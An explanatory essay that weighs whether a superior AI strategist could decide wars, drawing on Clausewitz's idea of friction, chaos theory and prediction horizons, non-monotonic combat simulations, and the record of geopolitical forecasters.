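# Limits of superior intelligence in war: friction, chaos and adversary adaptation

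## What is the dispute about superior intelligence in war?

Military theorists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a superior intelligence could achieve in war. Some expect that a machine which plans much better than any general would win wars for the state that owned it. Others think its advantage would be limited because orders miscarry, accidents decide battles, and enemies change their methods once they see what is beating them. This sceptical view goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Complexity theorists later added a mathematical argument about the limits of prediction.

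Both camps have recent advocates. Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, expects that within about a decade there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that far exceeds human ability in every useful field. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, does not guess whether AGI is coming, but asks what an army could do with it if it arrived. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) concludes that the military advantages would be real but are "easy to overstate".

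### Strategy, operations and tactics

How much superior intelligence helps in war depends largely on whether it is superior at strategy, operations or tactics. Strategy is the use of force for political ends, operations are the conduct of campaigns, and tactics are the fighting of single engagements. *The Campaign*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 manual on campaigning, traces the contest between Ulysses S. Grant and Robert E. Lee in the last year of the American Civil War through all three levels.

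President Lincoln's policy was to secure the South's unconditional surrender, and to do so soon, because he doubted that the Northern public would tolerate a long war. Grant, the general Lincoln settled on in March 1864, turned that policy into a strategy of destroying Lee's army and attacking on all fronts at once to encircle the South quickly.

In his operational plan, Grant gave each Union force a task. One army was to follow Lee wherever he went. William T. Sherman was to march into Georgia and wreck the South's means of making war. Smaller forces were to pin down Confederate troops in the Shenandoah Valley, threaten Richmond from another side and take the port of Mobile. Grant also moved on Richmond in a way that forced Lee to block him, and so to fight.

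Neither Grant nor Lee was much of an innovator in battlefield tactics. Both largely failed to grasp what rifled weapons did to soldiers in close order, and both suffered heavy losses, which only Grant could absorb. Union forces besieged Lee at Petersburg from June 1864 and captured his army at Appomattox on 9 April 1865.

Lee had won dramatic battles in earlier years, and they did not save the Confederacy. The Marine Corps draws a general lesson: bad strategy squanders success in the field far more often than brilliance in the field makes up for bad strategy. If that is right, it helps the case for a machine strategist, since good judgement is worth most at the top. It also means that a program's victories in single engagements are weak evidence of its worth as a strategist. (Theorists still dispute whether operations form a separate level at all, as the Australian Army Research Centre notes.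 The word is useful here simply as a name for the work that connects battles to the purpose of the war.)

### The machines in question

A general AI strategist would do the job of a supreme commander like Grant and his staff, setting and revising plans for a whole war across all its domains. Being much better than people at planning wars would be enough; it would not have to be a superintelligence. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

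Specialised AI does one task, such as finding targets, routing supplies or playing one simulated battle. Paul Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) describes one example, an AI fighter pilot that beat an experienced human pilot 15–0 in a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency. The program took head-on gunshots that human pilots are not allowed to take in training because of the risk of collision. It could not decide where an air force should base its fighters or whether to fight that day.

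A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can reason and act through written language. Military staff work is largely reading and writing, so language models are the obvious starting point for a general AI strategist. Researchers already test them in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where players make decisions and rules or umpires determine the results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models faced one another in a tournament of simulated nuclear crises.

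"Decisive" here means sufficient to settle the outcome of a war against a serious opponent, not just to improve the odds. Winning a battle rarely meets that standard, and defeating a weak enemy does not. Weisiger grants that armies with advanced AI would pull further ahead of armies unprepared for modern battle, but expects smaller gains against an advanced military that merely lacks AGI. The standard is still well below what some writers on AI call a "decisive strategic advantage", which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as enough military superiority to take over the world in effect. A planner could be decisive in a war over one province without bringing its owner close to that level of superiority.

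### Helping, helping a great deal, and settling the outcome

People on both sides often confuse three claims: that better planning helps, that it helps a great deal, and that it decides the outcome. Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning a war between them, and one of them then gets a better planner. If that state's chance rises to 55%, better planning helps. If it rises to 75%, better planning helps a great deal, and any general staff would value it highly. It would make sense to say that planning decides the outcome only if the chance rose to something like 97%.

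Nobody in this debate seriously denies that better planning helps, and some think it helps a great deal. Scharre concludes that machines can greatly outperform people in command and control, "a potential major advantage in war". In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the U.S. Army War College and the Army officer Dustin Blair make a largely similar case. They expect advanced AI to form strategic judgements far beyond human ability in certain complex domains, and they warn that a commander who rejects such advice may lose to an enemy who takes it. Their model is another of Grant's campaigns, the 1863 march on Vicksburg, which took the city although Sherman had expected disaster. Even so, they call the machine's future strategies only "possibly decisive". Zweibelson goes further and holds that a hostile AGI would be unstoppable for anyone without one.

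People can easily move from the modest claims to the strong one, because small advantages can accumulate. Suppose a war consists of 101 engagements, the better planner has a 55% chance of winning each, and whoever wins more of them wins the war. If the engagements are independent, the better planner wins the war about 84% of the time. With more engagements, that probability would approach certainty.

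That sum depends on two assumptions. The first is that the side with more victories wins the war, which the Marine Corps rejects, citing the American experience in Vietnam. The second is that the 55% stays at 55% while the enemy learns.

Sceptics mainly dispute the claim that planning settles the outcome. Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time against opponents who avoid being predictable. He writes that an AGI might have found "the best possible gamble" for the German attack on France in 1940, which succeeded at enormous risk, but it would still have been a gamble. These arguments are compatible with the more intelligent side having a 75% chance of victory.

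The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, to roughly the strongest form of the objection. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they discuss long-range planning in general, by companies as well as countries. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one than an AI engineer would have over a human engineer, and perhaps none. Applied to strategy in war, their view implies that better planning does not help a great deal.

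A different argument is often given the same name. In *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism*, Shaheer Ahmad (2026) argues that computing power and data cannot resolve war, because today's AI draws inferences from past data while a commander has to make sense of the unknown. Ahmad doubts that AI would be the better strategist, an objection that would no longer apply if a machine acquired the judgement he finds missing. Weisiger's argument would still apply, because he assumes a superior mind and asks how much it could do. His is therefore the harder challenge for anyone who expects AI to decide wars.

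### The objection in outline

The sceptics' case rests on three limits.

Any plan can fail in execution because soldiers get tired, vehicles break down, the weather turns bad and people misread orders. Clausewitz called the sum of these problems friction, and a brilliant plan is as exposed to it as a mediocre one.

The outcomes of war cannot be foreseen, because small causes can have very large effects. Slight errors in a commander's picture of the present grow until a forecast is no better than a guess, and greater intelligence does not improve forecasts beyond that point.

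Enemies look for counters to methods that are beating them, so a clever idea loses value with use. If they fear that the other side can predict their moves, they may choose among them at random, so part of every contest remains guesswork for both sides.

All three limits appear in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), the manual that sets out the service's basic philosophy. It describes war as "intrinsically unpredictable" and as a process of continuous mutual adaptation, and it treats complete control by a single decision-maker as inconsistent with the nature of war. The manual is about human commanders, but its objection to control by a single decision-maker also applies to a general AI strategist.

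Much of the dispute, though, is about a gap in this argument. No planner, however able, can escape these limits completely, but winning only requires doing better than the enemy. Rain falls on both armies, and the Marine Corps itself observes that chance favours neither side exclusively. A strategist who is surprised a little less often than the enemy, and who recovers faster, still has the advantage in a war that neither can predict. Compagnoni accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible, even for a superintelligence, but still concludes that such a mind would suffer no friction by comparison with people. To support their conclusion, sceptics have to show that the limits also reduce a very good planner's advantage over a merely competent one.

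AI may also add to the confusion. Zach Hughes, a U.S. Air Force pilot, made this case early in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020). He predicted that AI would thicken the fog of war, meaning the missing, late or false information on which commanders act. Machines would misread human intentions, speed up decisions and make deception easier. He noted that American defence leaders had promised near-total awareness of the battlefield from the networked forces of the 1990s and had not delivered it. If he is right, a state that delegates its planning to a machine will get new sources of error along with better plans.

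### Why the answer matters

A general AI strategist's value to a state depends on how much better it would do than a human commander with specialised AI, not one without any AI. Barak and Edelman draw a similar comparison between two imaginary firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. In war, the human commander's specialised AI would already find the targets, route the supplies and test possible plans in simulation, while the enemy's AI would also decide the war plan. If the three limits bind, the enemy's advantage is small, because most of what intelligence can contribute to war lies in tasks that specialised AI can do. Weisiger similarly expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI.

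Hill and Blair expect that commanders will have to stake lives on plans they cannot understand, because the most original strategies would be the hardest to explain. To manage this risk, they propose that several independently built AI systems check one another's plans. A state might accept that arrangement for a decisive advantage but not for a slight one.

The belief in a decisive advantage can itself be harmful, whether or not it is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warn of an all-out race toward AGI among states that expect the winner to enjoy an overwhelming and lasting lead. They regard such a race as a serious danger to the United States. Weisiger thinks that policymakers who accepted his view of war would see little reason for secrecy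 or haste, and even less for attacking a rival to stop it from building AGI first. If he is wrong and superior intelligence is less limited in war than he believes, a state that settled for specialised AI could lose a war to one that built AGI.

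## How does friction separate a plan from its result?

"Everything is very simple in War," Clausewitz writes in *On War*, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He explains this friction by comparing the commander to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, which should be easy with post-horses and a good road. But the next station has no fresh horses, or only poor ones, the country turns hilly, darkness falls, and the traveller arrives late, glad of a miserable bed. These mishaps are ordinary, but nobody could have listed them all in advance. In war they add up, and Clausewitz regards friction as the one idea that broadly accounts for the difference between real war and war on paper.

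### What friction consists of

Clausewitz traces friction to danger, physical effort, poor information and chance, all acting on an army of individuals. A battalion is made up of many men, and the least important of them can cause a delay, although on paper it is a single piece that moves when its commander gives an order. Friction acts everywhere in an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, and danger and exhaustion make it much worse.

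Chance disrupts a plan mostly through small things such as the weather. Fog hides the enemy until it is too late, or stops a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leaves the cavalry stuck in mud.

Information is also unreliable. Clausewitz estimates that three-quarters of what a commander must base his actions on is more or less hidden. He adds that most reports are false and that fear exaggerates them. Contradictory reports at least give the commander a reason to examine them. False reports that agree are more dangerous, because each seems to confirm the last until he makes a hurried decision that soon turns out to be foolish. Even true reports can do harm, because they arrive piecemeal and often tell a commander enough to make him doubt his plan but not enough to make a better one. Clausewitz treats poor information as one of the main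 sources of friction, though later writers often list it beside friction as "fog".

### What overcomes it

Sceptics often quote these passages, but *On War* devotes almost as much space to commanders who overcome friction. They need what Clausewitz calls *coup d'oeil*, the rapid recognition of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. They also need resolution, the courage to act on that truth despite their doubts.

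Several of Clausewitz's remarks support those who expect much from a superior strategist. He writes that an average mind may hit on the truth by luck, but that a weak understanding will show over many cases. He agrees with Napoleon that many of a general's problems would be worthy of Newton or Euler. He also thinks that the difficulties grow with rank and are greatest for the commander-in-chief, who must leave almost everything to genius, and that a theory of tactics is easier to write than a theory of strategy. Like the Marine Corps' lesson from Grant and Lee, this suggests that good judgement matters most in the highest command.

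But Clausewitz also observes that very clever people often lack resolution. When a campaign goes badly, the army begins to resist, and the commander has to hold exhausted and frightened men together by force of will. An iron will can break through the obstacles, but it wears out the army as well. The only thing Clausewitz thinks can reduce friction is an army's familiarity with war, which no general can supply on demand. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, though he values them highly if they include some of the things that go wrong in war.

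A machine strategist would have some of the qualities Clausewitz wants in a commander, such as staying calm during a false alarm. But it could not by itself make tired troops march faster, and it might have learned war mainly from records and simulations rather than experience.

### A plan of twenty steps

A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance of success. The whole plan then has about a 36% chance of success (0.95^20). If each step had a 99% chance, the plan's chance would rise to about 82%.

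Experienced officers distrust elaborate plans because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, a twenty-step plan succeeds about 36% of the time and a five-step plan about 77%. A planner who finds the five-step route to the same objective therefore more than doubles the chance of success, even if the soldiers are no more reliable.

Backups can achieve even more. If the planner provides two independent attempts at each of the 20 steps, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 times. The whole plan then succeeds about 95% of the time. Friction is no lower, since each attempt still fails one time in 20, but a single failure no longer ruins the operation. The best reply to the argument from friction is that a good planner can make a plan more reliable.

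If both attempts at every step go ahead together, the plan needs 40 units to do the work of 20. If the second waits to see whether the first has failed, the plan takes longer. A common reserve needs far fewer spares. Three spare attempts that the commander can use at any step raise the chance of success from 36% to about 97%, slightly better than 20 backups tied to particular steps. On average only one of the 20 first attempts fails, so most of the fixed backups would go unused. But a common reserve helps only if the commander learns quickly which step has failed and can get the reserve there in time. That takes accurate reports and something like Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil*, so poor information makes a common reserve less reliable.

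The example is also too simple, because real failures often have common causes. Rain that stops the first column on a road will probably stop the second. If one failure in five has a cause that defeats both attempts at a step, the plan with 20 fixed backups succeeds about 79% of the time instead of 95%. If every failure had such a cause, the backups would be useless and the success rate would fall back to 36%. A planner can reduce the problem by using a different method for the second attempt, such as sending supplies by rail if the first attempt is by road.

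Shared causes of failure can also raise the chance that a plan without backups succeeds above 36%. If the only possible failure were a storm that stopped all 20 steps together on one day in 20, the plan would succeed 95% of the time. Real operations fall between these cases, and no staff knows the true figures beforehand.

Friction can shrink a better planner's lead. Suppose that without friction a brilliant plan would always work and a mediocre one would work half the time. If friction leaves each plan only a 36% chance of proper execution, the brilliant one succeeds 36% of the time and the mediocre one 18%. The brilliant planner still succeeds twice as often, but the lead has fallen from 50 percentage points to 18. This example illustrates the sceptics' case, but it assumes that both planners are equally bad at allowing for friction, and a superior planner should be better at that too.

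### Why Watts thinks friction will last

Barry Watts has made the fullest case that technology cannot eliminate friction. He is a retired U.S. Air Force officer who flew over North Vietnam and worked on the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) traces friction to the limits of human bodies and minds, to information that nobody can bring together in time, and to the fact that small events can have large effects in combat.

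His most striking evidence on human limits is a comparison across 130 years. A historian of the Confederate Army of Northern Virginia observed that its men could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. In 1991, the American-led coalition's ground offensive against Iraq began to break down on its fourth day, when many commanders had hardly slept. The theater commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, no longer knew where his leading forces were. Part of Iraq's Republican Guard, which he had meant to destroy, escaped, and its tanks threatened Kuwait again in October 1994.

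Watts explains the problem of scattered information using the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can collect all the knowledge spread among the people in a market. In war, some of what a commander needs to know is far away, some does not exist yet, and some consists of skills that soldiers have but could not put into words. Such gaps badly hurt the coalition's air campaign against Iraq's nuclear programme. By the last days of the war, the coalition had identified fewer than half of the programme's sites, and precise bombs were no use against the ones it did not know about.

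Having the facts may not be enough either. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's most important diplomatic code. The attack still came as a surprise, because the signs that mattered were mixed in with false alarms and irrelevant reports.

These arguments do not all apply equally to a machine. A general AI strategist would not need sleep, although the troops under its command would. It might have picked out the right signals in 1941, since a superior intelligence should excel at sorting through a mass of reports. But it could not have deduced the location of every Iraqi nuclear site if nobody had collected the evidence. Watts concludes that friction will last as long as human beings, with their purposes and weaknesses, remain an integral part of war. A force made up largely of machines would test that claim, but it would still have to act on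 incomplete information.

Watts also suspects that friction has not diminished much, but his case for this is weaker. He compares Germany's defeat of France in 1940 with the Gulf War. In both, the winner could make roughly two moves for each one by the loser, who was soon reduced to saving whatever forces it could. He judges from this that the imbalance in friction was about the same in both wars, though he admits that his measures are rough and incomplete. His idea of friction is also so broad, covering everything from rain to a mismatch between a war's methods and its political aims, that it is hard to say what evidence would show that friction had declined.

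### Less friction than the enemy

Watts is more persuasive when he argues that the outcome of combat depends on the difference between the two sides' friction, not on how much either side suffers. The coalition had plenty of friction in 1991. On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad helped spoil more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. But Iraq's friction was far worse. Coalition fighters and bombers flew over 68,000 armed sorties, while Iraq's flew fewer than 1,000.

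Clausewitz writes that unfamiliar ground is difficult for both armies, but that a commander who overcomes the difficulty by talent and practice gains a great advantage. RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) describes pencilled notes in which the American air-combat theorist John Boyd complains that Clausewitz worries about reducing his own side's friction and neglects to increase the enemy's. A machine strategist could try to do both, for example by planning simple operations for its own forces while giving the enemy several false threats to sort out.

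Air combat gives some idea of how much a difference in friction matters. Watts cites a study of 112 engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one aircraft was lost. In 81% of the losses, on both sides, the crew either did not know it was under attack or found out too late to respond. Later trials showed the effect of better information. Some American F-15 fighters received a data link, the Joint Tactical Information Distribution System, which showed pilots where friendly and hostile aircraft were and which targets their companions had chosen. They flew against F-15s that had no link but were supported by airborne radar planes. The F-15s with the link won by four to one or better, even though F-15s supported by radar planes had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without a loss in the Gulf War.

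A four-to-one advantage from information alone is strong evidence that reducing friction can help a great deal, but weaker evidence about whole wars. Watts doubts that anyone can measure friction in the same way above the tactical level, because political aims shape campaigns so heavily. He also points out that if the enemy acquires a similar link, the advantage returns to whichever pilots use it better. If only one side had a general AI strategist, the two sides could differ greatly in how well they used the same information.

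### What new technology removes and what it adds

In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Nikolas Gardner (2024) argues that sensors, networks, autonomous machines and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction, while they amplify others and may introduce new ones. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that brigades using Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to help find targets, matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. By Clausewitz's reasoning, this reduces one source of friction, because each additional person can cause a delay.

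However, copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas two thousand people make many different mistakes and some of them will notice the mistakes of others. In the 20-step example, a shared mistake is the common cause that makes backups fail together.

False data is the oldest of the added problems. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the costly project as mildly successful at best and easy to spoof. A military's own personnel can also corrupt its data. Gallitelli recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and that only 2% of American commanders in a later study considered the body count an effective measure of success. A planning system that relied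 on these counts would have overestimated enemy losses.

Small changes to an object's appearance can fool image-recognition programs. In one test Hughes mentions, a few strips of tape made a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. In another, paint led a program to classify a model turtle as a rifle. Better training reduces such errors, but an enemy has a strong incentive to search for the ones that remain.

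Jamming cuts a force off from signals it depends on. In Ukraine, Russian jamming of satellite navigation has caused American-made guided shells to miss their targets. An army that spreads out its units expecting a network to connect them may be worse off when the network fails than an army that never had one.

More information can also overload the people who receive it. Hughes describes how each improvement that made fighters easier to fly left their pilots with more sensors and weapons to manage. Time pressure adds to the strain. As examples of what can happen, he cites the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An AI system could take over some of this work, but a human who has seconds to approve its recommendation may do so without really evaluating it.

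Hughes notes that people who supervise automatic systems tend to rely on them too much, as in accidents where the human in a self-driving car did not step in soon enough. A military staff may likewise put too much trust in a precise score from a simulation with too little friction in it. COA-GPT, an experimental system from a U.S. Army laboratory, uses language models to draft courses of action, the alternative plans among which a commander chooses, and tests them in simulation. A plan gains ten points for eliminating an enemy force or taking key terrain and loses ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The system also counts the casualties on each side. Gallitelli argues that this scoring leaves out too much friction because it assumes that the planner can see everything and that every action has a definite effect.

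A staff that trusted such a score could choose the worse plan. Suppose that a 20-step plan would earn 100 points if everything worked, that a five-step plan would earn 60, and that either plan earns nothing if any step fails. In a simulation without friction, the longer plan scores higher. But if each step has a 95% chance of success, the longer plan would average about 36 points and the shorter one about 46.

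Designers can correct much of this by building simulations in which convoys arrive late, orders get lost and some reports are false, much as Clausewitz wanted for peacetime exercises. Fast planning would then help against friction. Gallitelli says that COA-GPT can produce a course of action in seconds and dozens of alternatives from one starting position, where a human staff can usually consider only two or three. When a step fails, a machine could have a new plan ready before a human staff did, if the report reaches it. It would still need reasonable estimates of how often things go wrong, and before a war begins those estimates have to come from exercises and from earlier wars against other enemies.

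## How far ahead can the course of a war be predicted?

A plan that allows for late convoys and lost orders still depends on a forecast of where both armies will be in a week or a month. If small errors in that forecast grow fast enough, a general AI planning the war would soon be guessing, as a human commander would.

### The prediction horizon

In mathematics, chaos is behaviour that follows fixed rules but in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in the 1960s in a simple computer model of the weather, which had no random elements. As Valle (2000) recounts in *Chaos, Complexity and Deterrence*, a difference of less than one part in a thousand in the starting values led to large differences in the weather the model later produced.

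In a chaotic system, a small error grows by roughly the same factor in each unit of time, like a debt at compound interest. If δ is the initial error and λ is the rate at which errors grow, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some larger size, Δ. The time this takes is the prediction horizon, T:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time the number inside it is multiplied by the same factor. Large improvements in measurement therefore extend the horizon only modestly. Suppose a staff knows the position of the enemy's main force to within 1 km, the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 100 km, and errors double every day. Then λ is about 0.69 per day and the horizon is about 6.6 days. Reports ten times as accurate would extend it to about 10 days, and each further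 tenfold improvement would add only 3.3 days.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzes an example based on pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it strikes a part of the disk that faces a slightly different direction. The reflection doubles that difference in angle, and the ball moves further from its expected path as it travels to the next disk. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce.

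An error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5^12 is about 244 million). By then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. A player who knew the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about four more, so the first would extend the prediction to between seven and eight bounces and the second to the atomic limit of about 12. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further. Extra intelligence does not help with the calculation, because the geometry is simple enough for a schoolchild.

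Sceptics can fairly conclude that foresight has a limit, but the same figures show that it may be able to improve a good deal before reaching that limit. A player who can predict 12 bounces instead of three sees four times as far ahead. In the military example, the side with reports ten times as accurate sees 3.3 days further than its enemy. That advantage would matter a great deal in a campaign like the ground offensive of 1991, which lasted about four days, but much less in a war that lasted for years.

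A forecaster who cannot predict a single outcome may still know the odds. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the local climate record. We can't use that record to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but we can use it to predict that July will probably be warmer than January. A general who knew the odds of each plan could choose the best gamble without knowing how it would turn out.

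### A battle in which extra troops can lose

Chaos can appear even in a very simple model of a battle. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a 1991 study for the RAND Corporation, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa examined a small computer model in which two sides wear each other down, call up reserves and eventually withdraw. They found that giving one side more strength could make its result worse, and that such reversals were widespread. They traced the reversals to chaos that arose when a side's decision to reinforce depended on the state of the battle.

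William Vinyard, a U.S. Marine Corps major, rebuilt the model for his master's thesis, *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (2001). The thesis gives the following rules for the two sides, Blue and Red.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses at each step | 1 soldier for every 2,048 Red soldiers | 1 soldier for every 512 Blue soldiers |
| Calls for reinforcements when | Red outnumbers Blue by 4 to 1 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red outnumbers Blue by 2.5 to 1 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
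| Withdraws when | Red outnumbers Blue by 10 to 1 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | Red outnumbers Blue by 1.5 to 1 or less, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

Each side has five blocks of 300 reserves, and a block arrives 70 steps after the side calls for it. Blue's soldiers are four times as effective as Red's, as they might be if defending prepared positions. The side that withdraws loses.

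Suppose Blue starts with 450 soldiers and Red with 780, and each side waits for one block of reinforcements to arrive before calling for another. Red outnumbers Blue by only 1.7 to 1, so it calls for a block at once. When the block arrives, the ratio is still only 2.4 to 1, so Red calls again. By step 140, about 1,265 Red soldiers face 390 Blue ones. Blue soon drops below 360, which is 80% of its starting strength, and calls for its first block, which arrives just in time to keep it from withdrawing. Red then brings up two more blocks. Around step 635 Blue falls below 360 again, but it reaches its withdrawal point of 315 about four steps before its next block is due, so Red wins.

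If Red starts with 50 more soldiers, for a total of 830, it again calls for a block at once. When the block arrives, the ratio is 2.53 to 1, just above the level at which Red would ask for another, so it does not. Blue's first block arrives around step 266, leaving about 930 Red soldiers against 630 Blue ones. The ratio is now below 1.5 to 1, so Red withdraws and loses. Without the extra 50 soldiers, Red would have called for a second block and won.

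Vinyard reports that when Blue starts with 450 soldiers in the model, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's strength rises from 700 to 1,800. A commander who could only estimate Red's numbers to within 50 could not tell who would win. But when Blue starts with 900, Red begins to win at about 2,800 soldiers and keeps winning with any larger force.

The horizon formula also applies to rounding error in the model's arithmetic. Vinyard ran a version without withdrawals twice, starting with 20 Blue and 40 Red soldiers. One run used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 17 digits, and the other kept more. By step 3,278, the ratios of Red to Blue in the two runs differed by more than one, enough for a side to call up reserves in one run and not in the other. Each extra digit cuts the initial error to a tenth and added about 224 steps before the runs diverged. Following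 one battle exactly for 20,000 steps would take about 90 digits.

The commanders in this model arguably show poor judgement. In the run with 830 Red soldiers, Red gives up with 1,200 reserves unused. Vinyard describes a 1994 reply by an analyst named Cooper, who found that the reversals vanish if a side counts its reserves before deciding to withdraw. Other critics largely removed the reversals by replacing the fixed thresholds with decisions that took account of the mission. On this evidence, good judgement can remove some of the chaos in a battle, which supports the case for a superior strategist. But better rules may not remove all of it. Vinyard also cites analysts who found reversals in a much larger U.S. Army model and checked that errors in its code or data were not the cause.

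To reduce the reversals, Vinyard let the loss rates vary randomly a little around their original values, ran each starting position 1,000 times and recorded how often Red won. This replaced an irregular mix of wins and losses with odds that changed smoothly with the size of the forces. Random loss rates reduced his measure of the reversals about ten-thousandfold on average. Adding randomness in the wrong places made the reversals as much as a hundred times worse, which supports the warning in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) that analysts must add it with great care.

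Such accidents could decide the result of any single simulation, so a planner would need to simulate each course of action many times, perhaps a thousand, with realistic variation, to compare the odds. Machines are well suited to running so many simulations, but the odds are only as reliable as the simulation's rules.

### Is war chaotic, or only like chaos?

The historian Alan Beyerchen's 1992 essay *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War* made the best-known link between Clausewitz and the mathematics of nonlinear systems. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole is the sum of its parts. Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before mathematicians had developed the vocabulary. A delayed message can lose a battle, so effects are not proportional to causes. Each side's actions also depend on what the other does, so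 an analyst cannot study each army separately and add up the results.

In an image Beyerchen emphasizes, Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that a theory of war must balance among passion, chance and political purpose, like an object suspended between three magnets. A real pendulum hung over three magnets swings irregularly before it settles, and two releases from almost the same point can end at different magnets. In Beyerchen's reading, war is unpredictable because of the way its forces act on one another, so better information cannot make it predictable.

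This is persuasive as an account of Clausewitz, but it does not prove that war is chaotic in the mathematical sense. Nonlinear systems are often predictable. Valle, then a student at the U.S. National War College, illustrates this with an equation for the size of a population. If x is this year's value and k is the growth rate, next year's value is kx(1 − x). When k is below 3, the population settles at a steady level. Between 3 and about 3.57, it cycles among two, four, eight or more values, and above that it can become chaotic.

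At k = 4, Vinyard compared two sequences whose starting values differed by about two parts in 10 quadrillion, and they visibly separated between the 40th and 50th steps. Errors in this equation double at each step on average, so by the horizon formula the error reaches 0.1 after about 49 steps. This calculation is possible because the rule never changes and a single number describes the state of the system.

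War has no such equation. Its state includes morale, political will and intentions, which nobody can measure on one scale, and its rules change as people learn. No one has measured λ for a war, so no one can calculate its horizon. Parts of war, such as the weather, are chaotic in the strict sense, but for war as a whole chaos is at present an analogy, although a good one. Valle builds a small mathematical model of deterrence but similarly doubts that anyone can supply meaningful numbers for it.

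This weakens the sceptics' argument in one respect. Each tenfold improvement in knowledge extends foresight by the same small amount only if errors grow exponentially. In a war where errors grew more slowly, better information would extend foresight further.

However, war may also be harder to predict than a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some kinds of chaos the odds themselves change unpredictably, so even past averages are misleading. Similarly, a new weapon or the collapse of an alliance can make earlier wars a poor guide, in which case a planner could not know even the odds of each outcome.

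Weather forecasters test how predictable the weather is by running their models from several slightly different starting points. They can have some confidence in the results if they agree, but widely scattered results show that the situation is unstable. Valle suggests using models of international conflict in the same way, to find the conditions under which events become uncontrollable. A strategist could likewise favor plans that succeed from many slightly different starting points over plans that depend on an exact one.

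### The record of forecasters

A more direct way to judge how far ahead people can predict is to score their forecasts against what happened. In 2010 the American government launched a forecasting tournament, known as ACE, to find the best ways of collecting and combining judgements about world events. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), it involved over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Researchers used the term "superforecasters" for the people whose predictions were consistently among the best.

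A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event truly has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22, and one who says 70% will average 0.21. No amount of intelligence can lower the average further, because the remaining error comes from chance.

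*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that trained people are already close to the limit of how well geopolitical events such as elections can be forecast. It therefore predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than they can, particularly if they work in teams with simple automated tools. If this is right, an AI strategist would predict the course of a war little better than a good human staff.

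When the essay appeared in 2025, AI was still well behind superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model tested and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The scores came from ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

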